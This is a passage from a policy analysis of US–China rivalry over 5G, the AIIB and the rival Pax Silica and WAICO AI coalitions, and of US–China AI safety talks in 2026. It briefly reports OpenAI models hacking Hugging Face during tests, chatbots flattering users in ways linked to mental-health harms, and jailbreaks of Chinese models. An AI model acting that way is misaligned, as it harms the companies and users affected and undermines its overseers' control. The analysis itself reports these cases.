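American chip controls had a more tangible effect. In May 2020 the Commerce Department moved to stop Huawei from obtaining chips made with American technology, including those from TSMC. Britain had decided in January to allow Huawei a limited role in its 5G networks. In July it banned the company, largely because the American government wanted it to, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *China pushes Huawei, Washington pulls another way*. But the controls also meant that Huawei would have to redesign its equipment around other chips, and British security officials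 could no longer vouch for it. British operators have until the end of 2027 to remove the Huawei equipment they had installed.

### Which countries complied

*The US Way or Huawei?* (Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen, 2023) classified 70 of the world's larger economies by their policies on Huawei as of October 2021. Only six had fully banned Huawei from 5G. Another 23 had imposed considerable restrictions or had operators that mostly avoided it, 23 were open to using it, and 18 were using it freely.

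They then tested what distinguished these groups and found that military dependence on the United States was the best predictor. In their model, a country with the fewest American troops had a 44% chance of using Huawei without restrictions and a 2% chance of banning it fully. For the country with the most troops, those chances were 5% and 25%. Countries that bought more American weapons were also more likely to reject Huawei, but trade with the United States made no measurable difference.

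This pattern does not prove that American pressure caused the bans. Governments that host American troops often have their own reasons to distrust China. Sweden, for example, cited its own national security when it banned Huawei. South Korea is one exception to the pattern, since it hosts a large American force but was open to Huawei in 2021.

Still, the classification matches the AI coalitions of 2026 quite well. The table applies it to the Pax Silica and WAICO signatories in the sample, leaving out the United States, China and the EU. Kazakhstan appears in both columns.

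| Policy on Huawei in October 2021 | All 70 countries | Pax Silica signatories | WAICO signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Considerable restrictions | 23 | 9 | 2 |
| Open to Huawei | 23 | 2 | 6 |
| Full use | 18 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 70 | 20 | 15 |

Thirteen of the 20 Pax Silica countries had restricted or banned Huawei, compared with two of the 15 WAICO countries. Most of these governments had therefore shown which side they leaned toward years before the State Department drafted its letter. The exceptions suggest that many governments treat equipment and diplomacy separately. Vietnam never formally barred Huawei, but its phone companies avoided the equipment, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Huawei Is Winning the 5G Race*. Vietnam still signed the WAICO Agreement. The United Arab Emirates used Huawei freely and later joined Pax Silica.

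Several governments that went along with the United States avoided saying so. France let it be known that it would not renew operators' licences for Huawei equipment. Canada postponed its decision for so long that its phone companies chose other suppliers rather than risk having to replace Huawei's equipment later. The government announced a ban only in 2022. *Non-decision decisions in the Huawei 5G dilemma*, a study of Japan, Britain and Germany, found that all three governments avoided a clear, final decision while making it less likely that Huawei would take part. A WAICO signatory could similarly avoid a clear decision by never ratifying the treaty.

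The campaign had much less success where the United States had fewer military ties or nothing to sell. The Council on Foreign Relations concluded that threats to cut intelligence sharing would rarely persuade countries that were not close security partners. It attributed the limited results mainly to the lack of an American company that could supply a complete 5G network. The European companies Nokia and Ericsson could, but usually at a higher price. Huawei lost much of its European 5G business but kept building networks in Africa, the Middle East and parts of Asia, according to Inside Towers' *Huawei Shows Growth Despite U.S. Ban*.

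### Where the Huawei count stands in Europe

The most recent counts cover only the EU, and they depend on what qualifies as a restriction. *Eleven EU countries took 5G security measures to ban Huawei, ZTE* (Kroet, 2024) reported that 11 of the 27 member states had used legal powers against high-risk suppliers. Two months later, *Update on 5G security measures across Europe* (Cullen International, 2024) found explicit bans in only four: Estonia, Germany, Romania and Sweden. By January 2026, the number of states that had used legal powers had reached 13, just under half.

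Even an explicit ban can leave most of the equipment in place. Germany counts as having one because of an agreement its government reached with three phone companies in July 2024, which Rühlig considers largely symbolic. He expected Chinese suppliers to keep about 60% of the German radio network until at least 2028. In November 2026 the German government was considering classifying 5G base stations as especially sensitive for the first time (Semlali, 2026, *L’Allemagne envisage d’élargir les restrictions visant les équipements chinois*). The interior ministry cited growing risks to critical infrastructure. If the ban follows, it will come eight years after the Americans first asked for one.

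The main obstacle is the cost of replacing equipment that already works. Seventeen European telecoms executives put it at up to €40 billion, according to Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026). The Austrian operator Drei told Xinhua that a large-scale replacement would cost it several hundred million euros and take years. These companies would have to pay for the change, so their estimates are probably high, but replacing thousands of radio sites is bound to be expensive.

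The European Commission proposed in January 2026 to make the restrictions binding and give operators 36 months to remove risky equipment. Germany and Spain led the opposition, and by September EU governments wanted a more flexible deadline. In early December they also dropped a provision for designating whole countries as cybersecurity risks, reportedly because they feared Chinese retaliation (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*). After eight years of American pressure, EU governments were still willing to let the EU ban individual companies, but not to declare China itself a risk.

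### Britain and the infrastructure bank

Xi Jinping proposed the AIIB in October 2013. According to the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, American officials doubted the bank's transparency and governance and worried that it would conflict with existing lenders. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported at the time that the officials urged allies not to join, arguing that countries acting together could push for higher lending standards more effectively from outside.

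Britain applied to join the bank on 12 March 2015, less than three weeks before the deadline to become a founding member. An anonymous White House official accused it of "constant accommodation" of China. France, Germany and Italy followed within days, according to the Stimson Center (2015). The United States had also pressed Japan, South Korea and Australia not to join, but only Japan stayed out.

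Britain had good commercial reasons to join the bank. Its companies could hope for construction and finance contracts, and members did not have to leave the World Bank or stop buying American products. Officials within the British government had doubts, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Back in the day*, but Prime Minister David Cameron could use the National Security Council to settle the matter. The only known American penalty was public criticism.

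American officials soon went from discouraging membership in the bank to asking Britain, a member, to influence it from inside. The White House urged Britain to "use its voice to push for adoption of high standards", in a statement quoted by Bruegel (2015).

The bank started with 57 founding members and had 111 approved members in July 2026, according to AIIB (2026). Approved members must complete their domestic procedures and make a first payment before they fully join, so the 111, like WAICO's 38 signatories, include some countries that have not finished joining. The AIIB has more members than any other development bank except the World Bank, which it has not displaced. By September 2024 the AIIB had approved investments of $54.87 billion, the South China Morning Post reported, or between $6 billion and $7 billion a year. The United States probably lost more prestige through its quarrel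 with Britain than it has lost influence because of the bank.

### Why the results differed

Britain defied the United States over the bank but gave in over Huawei five years later, although the two countries were equally close allies both times. By then, British relations with China had deteriorated and Cameron had left office, so more had changed than the American demand. But Huawei equipment, unlike a seat on the bank's board, could plausibly endanger the intelligence that the two countries shared.

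| Condition | Huawei, from 2018 | AIIB, 2015 | WAICO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Threats to intelligence sharing, empty in Germany's case, and chip controls on Huawei | Public criticism | Exclusion from Pax Silica, not known to have happened |
| Substitute | Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung, often more expensive | Existing lenders, which members could keep using | American chips and models, Chinese models often cheaper |
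| Security alliance | Common among countries that complied | Did not stop Britain, France, Germany or Italy | Few signatories rely on American troops |
| What a country gives up | Equipment | Membership | Membership |

Threatening a country with a penalty works only if the country believes the threat and cares about the penalty. Cutting off intelligence to Germany would also have hurt the United States, so German officials had reason to doubt the threat. The chip controls were more credible because they targeted Huawei and did not require the United States to punish an ally.

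A phone company that gives up Huawei must buy equipment from another supplier, and Ilaria Mazzocco, a China specialist at a Washington think tank, told DW that most alternatives were "much more expensive". A government that stays out of an organisation does not need to replace it, so the American demand should be easier to meet in that case. But the demand is also harder to justify, because joining an organisation does not displace anything American.

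By these standards, the demand about WAICO is unlikely to succeed. It concerns membership, as the AIIB dispute did, and most of the countries it would have to persuade do not depend on the United States for their defense. EU countries had stayed out of WAICO before the letter became public, so their absence is not evidence that the demand works. However, countries would give up less by staying out of WAICO than by staying out of the AIIB, because the AIIB offered them construction contracts and WAICO has no published budget. A government might therefore give up WAICO for a fairly modest reward.

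### How AI differs from a mobile network

AI data centres resemble 5G networks in some ways. They are expensive physical installations whose owners depend on foreign suppliers for years, and the American government can require licences for the chips. The government is in a stronger position than it was with 5G because American companies make the best AI chips. Many countries have yet to build large data centres, so they could still exclude Chinese hardware without tearing anything out. Europe's €40 billion estimate is a good argument for raising the question before they build.

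AI models are much harder to exclude than 5G equipment. A 5G supplier needs contracts with a handful of phone companies and must deliver and maintain thousands of radio units. Sweden could ban Chinese equipment by writing a condition into the licences it auctioned in 2020. A student or a bank can download an open-weight model without signing a contract, and customs has no shipment to inspect. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have billions of downloads.

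A government could still ban Chinese models from its ministries or public contracts, and it could block Chinese cloud services. But controlling private use would require inspecting the software on companies' computers, and a developer could rename or retrain a model to hide its origin. Chip controls cannot prevent private use either, although they may slow the training of the next Chinese model.

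Price also favours China, at least for now. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, argues in the CEIAS collection that publishing model weights destroys the developers' pricing power. Chinese companies may therefore lack the money to keep competing. If she is right, the cheap alternative to American models could weaken without any diplomatic pressure.

Countries are therefore more likely to comply with a demand about data centres than with one about models or WAICO membership. The choice in the draft letter, as quoted, was between memberships, but the United States can apply the most pressure through chips. A licence that required the buyer to keep Chinese hardware away from American processors would follow the 5G precedent, the more successful of the two.

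### The case for an exclusive coalition

Current and former American officials are the main people arguing for making countries choose. The unnamed official behind the August report argued that partners "can't have it both ways". One reason is to protect technology. If a country that hosts advanced American chips also works closely with Chinese engineers, those engineers may learn how the systems work or gain access to computing power that export controls deny them.

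This is a serious risk, but membership is a poor sign of it, because a country can let Chinese engineers into its data centres without joining. Licence conditions and inspections address the risk more directly.

Exclusivity might also stop countries from using one membership to extract concessions from the other side. A mineral exporter could threaten to move closer to China and get chips or loans that a loyal partner did not, and loyal partners might then start making threats too. But countries can bargain this way without joining anything, as Saudi Arabia does. Under exclusivity, the United States would also lose a friendly vote in WAICO's Council, the kind of influence the White House eventually asked Britain to use in the AIIB.

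The most persuasive argument is that China would find it harder to retaliate against countries that act together. If one country bans a Chinese supplier, China can punish it by restricting trade, as the EU governments feared in December. If dozens did so together, China would have to punish many of its own customers. Keith Krach, who ran the Clean Network, presented it as a group of countries and companies that trusted each other. Supporters quoted by his institute argue that such a group is "a lot harder for China to ignore". Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, similarly argued that the EU's refusal to name high-risk adversaries could reduce its influence.

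Solidarity helps when a country has to exclude equipment and expects to be punished for it. It matters less for WAICO, because about 80% of UN members have not signed the treaty and China has not visibly punished them. Solidarity also requires members to keep their commitments under pressure, and Telefónica's return to Huawei shows how easily those commitments can lapse in a loose coalition.

### The case against

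Critics argue that an ultimatum will drive away countries that have not chosen a side. Li Yong, the trade scholar who told Qi and Yin that Washington was drawing a "digital curtain", thinks a take-it-or-leave-it demand will fail because governments want to choose independently. Li was speaking to a Chinese party newspaper, but some Western observers share part of the concern. The researcher Veronika Blablová noted in the CEIAS collection that rapid changes in American policy on access to models could make China look like the more stable and predictable partner. In *Making Space for China*, published by Project Syndicate in 2015, the British economist Jim O'Neill blamed the United States rather than Britain for the quarrel over the Asian infrastructure bank.

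Defenders of the demand can reply that an annoyed government will still want the best chips. No country is known to have left Pax Silica over it, and several would find it hard to build a large data centre without American suppliers. This argument is reasonable for rich countries planning such data centres, but the United States has less to withhold from a poor country that mainly wants training and a free model.

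This raises the objection that the American alternative offers countries too little. After studying the Huawei campaign, a Council on Foreign Relations task force recommended that the United States help finance 5G projects by Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung so that countries could afford to refuse Huawei. Pax Silica had no confirmed spending by mid-November 2026. American export loans could provide the money, but a government would want to see the terms before giving up anything in exchange.

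Exclusivity can also be expensive for American companies. A Wall Street Journal report cited by Qi and Yin said Apple was testing memory chips from two Chinese manufacturers during a severe shortage, although the Trump administration did not want it to buy them. The administration can tell Apple to pay more for other chips, but it will struggle to persuade poorer countries to accept a cost that one of the world's richest companies is trying to avoid.

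Finally, a public demand can raise the standing of the organisation it opposes. The Stimson Center judged that Britain's application boosted the AIIB's legitimacy, and the American rebuke made that application front-page news. WAICO has not yet had such a success, since its signatories include few close American partners. Of those partners, Singapore would do the most damage to the American campaign by joining. If it did so after a public American warning, WAICO would gain a technically capable member and evidence that a founder of Pax Silica was willing to ignore the United States.

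## What the split means for shared rules on AI safety

China and the United States together have about 90% of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers, so safety rules that only one of them accepted would not cover many of the most capable models. The two governments have discussed such rules mainly with each other. Neither WAICO nor Pax Silica appears to have produced any safety work. Both countries take part in the UN's AI forum, but it has no power over developers.

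### Where safety work needs both powers

Outsiders can test a model before its release only if the developer lets them. Tanner and colleagues report that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements for such tests with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They mention no such agreement with a Chinese company. Anyone can test an open-weight model after its release, but by then attackers can download it too.

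Incident reporting means that governments or companies warn each other when an AI system causes serious harm or nearly does. They first have to agree on what counts as an incident. Officials in California and New York have coordinated their definitions, because reports that follow different methods are hard to compare. Agreeing will be harder for China and the United States than for two American states that regulate the same companies.

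A breach at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, shows how many countries one incident can involve. OpenAI's models hacked the company in the summer of 2026, during tests of unreleased systems. Hugging Face's French chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that the safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team from using those models for defence. The team used an open Chinese model instead, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

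Limits on dangerous uses fail if a user can get the same help from a developer in another country. At the same Security Council meeting, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Verification is probably the hardest step, because the United States and China would each have to learn something about what the other's developers do in their data centres.

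### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The UN General Assembly has set up a scientific panel on AI and a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the United Nations, the panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, five days before the dialogue opened in Geneva.

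The panel found that AI agents' capacity to carry out software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. At that pace, their capacity would grow roughly three- to sixfold between the Geneva meeting and the next one, in New York in May 2027. The panel also documented links between severe mental health harms and chatbots' tendency to flatter users and agree with them. It warned that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act.

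The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's work. They called the report a common baseline for all governments, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. Leaving out recommendations may make the report easier for China and the United States to accept, since either can agree with a finding about AI agents without accepting the UN's authority to regulate them. But it also lets a government welcome the report without acting on it.

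The dialogue on 6 and 7 July was the first AI forum to bring together all 193 UN member states, along with companies, researchers and campaigners. Organisers had spent six months consulting these groups and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first.

Most UN members have no frontier developer to regulate. They would receive the training and equipment themselves, whereas safety rules would mainly apply to companies in a few other countries. Their ranking therefore doesn't show that they reject safety rules. It also helps explain the appeal of WAICO, which promises what governments said they wanted most.

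The United States took part in the first UN Global AI Dialogue only at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. She also argued that companies often understand the technology's development better than governments and should help shape standards, according to G20 Interfaith's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*.

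Strickland's rank is fairly weak evidence of American indifference, since the EU's statement came from a European Commission director-general and China's ambassador in Geneva spoke for his country on the "AI divide" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"*, 2026). American policy is a better guide. Michael Kratsios, who runs the office where Strickland works, had told the New Delhi summit in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (New India Abroad, *U.S. rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit*). In September President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

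The UN's own process is fragile too. The General Assembly gave the panel three years but has so far authorised only one more session of the dialogue. Magliveras points out that neither can produce binding rules and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. Participants in the Brookings dialogue in July doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless China and the United States cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models. One participant suggested that the UN could still coordinate the work of existing institutions.

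### What each coalition says about safety

On paper, WAICO has a stronger commitment to safety than Pax Silica. One of its four purposes is to address the risks of AI collectively and promote AI that is "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy". The AI Opportunity Statement puts growth first, and Pax Silica's other texts deal mainly with supply chains and the protection of technology. A data centre can meet every Pax Silica condition on trusted equipment and still run a model that helps people make weapons.

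WAICO's idea of safety also differs from that of most Western safety researchers. Veronika Blablová writes in the CEIAS collection that WAICO treats AI safety and governance as a matter of distributing capabilities to states that lack them. This makes some sense, because a country without engineers cannot test a model or repair its own systems after an attack. But training those engineers does not make a dangerous model safer or oblige a Chinese developer to delay releasing one.

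Neither coalition had published any safety tests, incident reports or agreed limits on dangerous uses by early December. This is more understandable for WAICO, since its treaty was probably not yet in force. None of the working groups proposed for Pax Silica in November has model testing as its stated subject, though the one on technology security could try to keep powerful models away from criminals.

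Countries in each coalition do safety work outside it. American and British government testers examined Kimi K3 under their own arrangements rather than through Pax Silica. At a UN telecommunications summit in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models. The academy could presumably bring this project to WAICO later, but it chose a forum where Western organisations were already present.

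WAICO could help make Chinese AI models safer, which Pax Silica cannot easily do. Blablová cites studies in which the safeguards of some leading Chinese models were easier to get around, or *jailbreak*, than those of comparable Western ones. She suggests that WAICO could encourage stricter safety tests. Chinese companies might listen to WAICO's members more readily than to American officials, because many of the members are potential customers. But the members would need people who could run the tests, and China might not welcome a standard that its own companies failed.

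### The direct channel between China and the United States

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in May 2024, under President Biden. They reached no substantive agreement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed the plan for talks but did not mention a protocol.

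American officials then pursued talks with China while putting pressure on third countries. On 21 July Reuters reported that the talks would take place in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Reuters revealed the State Department's draft letter more than three weeks later. The talks still went ahead in September, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security.

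Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, after which both governments published lists of what they had agreed. These included an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", with another exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which are almost identical except in their name for the technology. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence" and said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout.

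The disagreement over the name is harmless, but neither government said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which events would be serious enough to use the channel, or what the two sides would tell each other. An incident might be an American laboratory losing control of a model during a test, or a Chinese company discovering that criminals had used its open model to attack a bank. In both cases officials would have to admit a weakness to their main rival, and without a rule they would be tempted to wait.

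The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes them as a minimum for managing AI safety. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

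China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains neither point. It reports that Xi called for more communication on AI's safety risks and said that AI should always remain "under human control". That is compatible with what Trump and Bessent described, but the account presents it as Xi's opinion, not as an agreement.

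| Subject | American source | Chinese source |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, with an exchange in November | White House fact sheet, September | Official list of outcomes, September |
| Channel for AI incidents | White House fact sheet, September | Official list of outcomes, September |
| Joint guardrails | Trump's remarks, November | Not in the written account |
| Humans involved in military AI decisions | Bessent's interview, November | Not in the written account |
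| AI always under human control | No matching written commitment known | Xi's remarks in the written account, November |

The military understanding could be the most important of these, but "involved" can mean many things. An officer who approves each strike is involved, and so is one who watches a screen and can stop an attack within seconds. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. In June, Trump ordered the US Defense Department to update its directive on autonomous weapons. A change to that directive would be better evidence of a commitment than a television interview.

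It is unclear whether officials held the November exchange separately or counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange, and whether the incident channel was working by early December. Trump and Xi may meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which Xi said in September he intended to attend. That would give them a chance to put the guardrails in writing.

### The risk of split standards

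Several participants in the Brookings dialogue feared that WAICO and Pax Silica would together make people see AI governance as a contest between two sides. They also thought that China and the United States might adopt different standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as ordering goods or changing software. Agents from different companies need common ways to identify themselves, exchange messages and show what their users have authorised them to do.

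Suppose a Kenyan exporter's AI agent books space on a ship through a port in Panama. If Kenya followed a WAICO standard for identifying agents and Panama followed an American one, the exporter would need software for both. Safety would be a bigger problem than the inconvenience to trade, because a port that could not read the agent's credentials might be unable to tell whether the agent was legitimate, and investigators would struggle to trace it after an attack. Separate testing standards would also make it harder to compare the results of Chinese and American models.

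WAICO is supposed to align its members' technical standards, and Pax Silica plans a cargo platform, so both could contribute to such a split. But neither has yet issued a standard for AI agents or model tests, and the split could just as well come from companies that prefer their own systems. There are also signs of convergence. Participants in the Brookings dialogue noted that Chinese AI law already uses the main risk categories of the international AI safety reports: misuse, malfunction and systemic risk.

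There is better evidence that the debate itself is becoming two-sided. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan, a founding signatory of WAICO, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg took this partly as a criticism of American chip controls. A country that expects safety rules to keep it from buying chips has good reason to oppose those rules, even if it shares the concerns behind them. Pakistan's foreign minister also told the Council that keeping human judgment and control over AI was the top priority.

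Countries outside WAICO also worry about access. After the American government held back Anthropic's Fable 5, many Pax Silica signatories wanted assurances that they would keep access to American frontier models. Poorer countries and American allies therefore have a common interest in clear rules on when a government may withhold a model for safety reasons. They could pursue such rules together at the UN, but that would be harder if joining one coalition made them suspect in the other.

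Some institutions still include countries from both coalitions. The AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunications agency launched in July, includes leaders from Kazakhstan, Singapore, Togo and Estonia alongside executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. It therefore brings together WAICO signatories such as Togo and Pax Silica countries such as Singapore. Its first priority is to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, so it is not a safety body.

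### Why the coalitions may matter little

The other view is that the important safety decisions will come from direct talks between China and the United States, regardless of what other countries sign. The events of 2026 largely support this. The two governments agreed to set up an incident channel six weeks after the draft letter leaked, and neither needed its coalition's approval. In October the State Department warned partners against a "competing vision for super intelligence", and three weeks later Trump discussed guardrails with the leader promoting that vision.

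These talks have not eased the rivalry much. The United States tightened its controls on AI chips shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new controls would test the improved relationship. At the meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In September, Trump had written that China agreed with him on leaving AI "exactly where it is".

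The direct talks have therefore been more important than either coalition, but mostly because the coalitions have done nothing on safety. The talks' only written results are a dialogue and a channel with no published rules. If Trump or his successor lost interest, little would remain, and Trump's public statements give other governments little reason to rely on him.

An agreement between China and the United States would also leave out other countries. If criminals used a Chinese open-weight model to attack a hospital in Kenya, the Kenyan government would not be on the incident channel. It would depend on China or the United States to pass on a warning, and might get one sooner from whichever it had closer ties with. A UN alert system would serve Kenya better, but only if American and Chinese developers reported to it. WAICO could pass Chinese warnings to its members, and Pax Silica could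 pass American warnings to its own. That would help, but only Kazakhstan would be sure to receive both.
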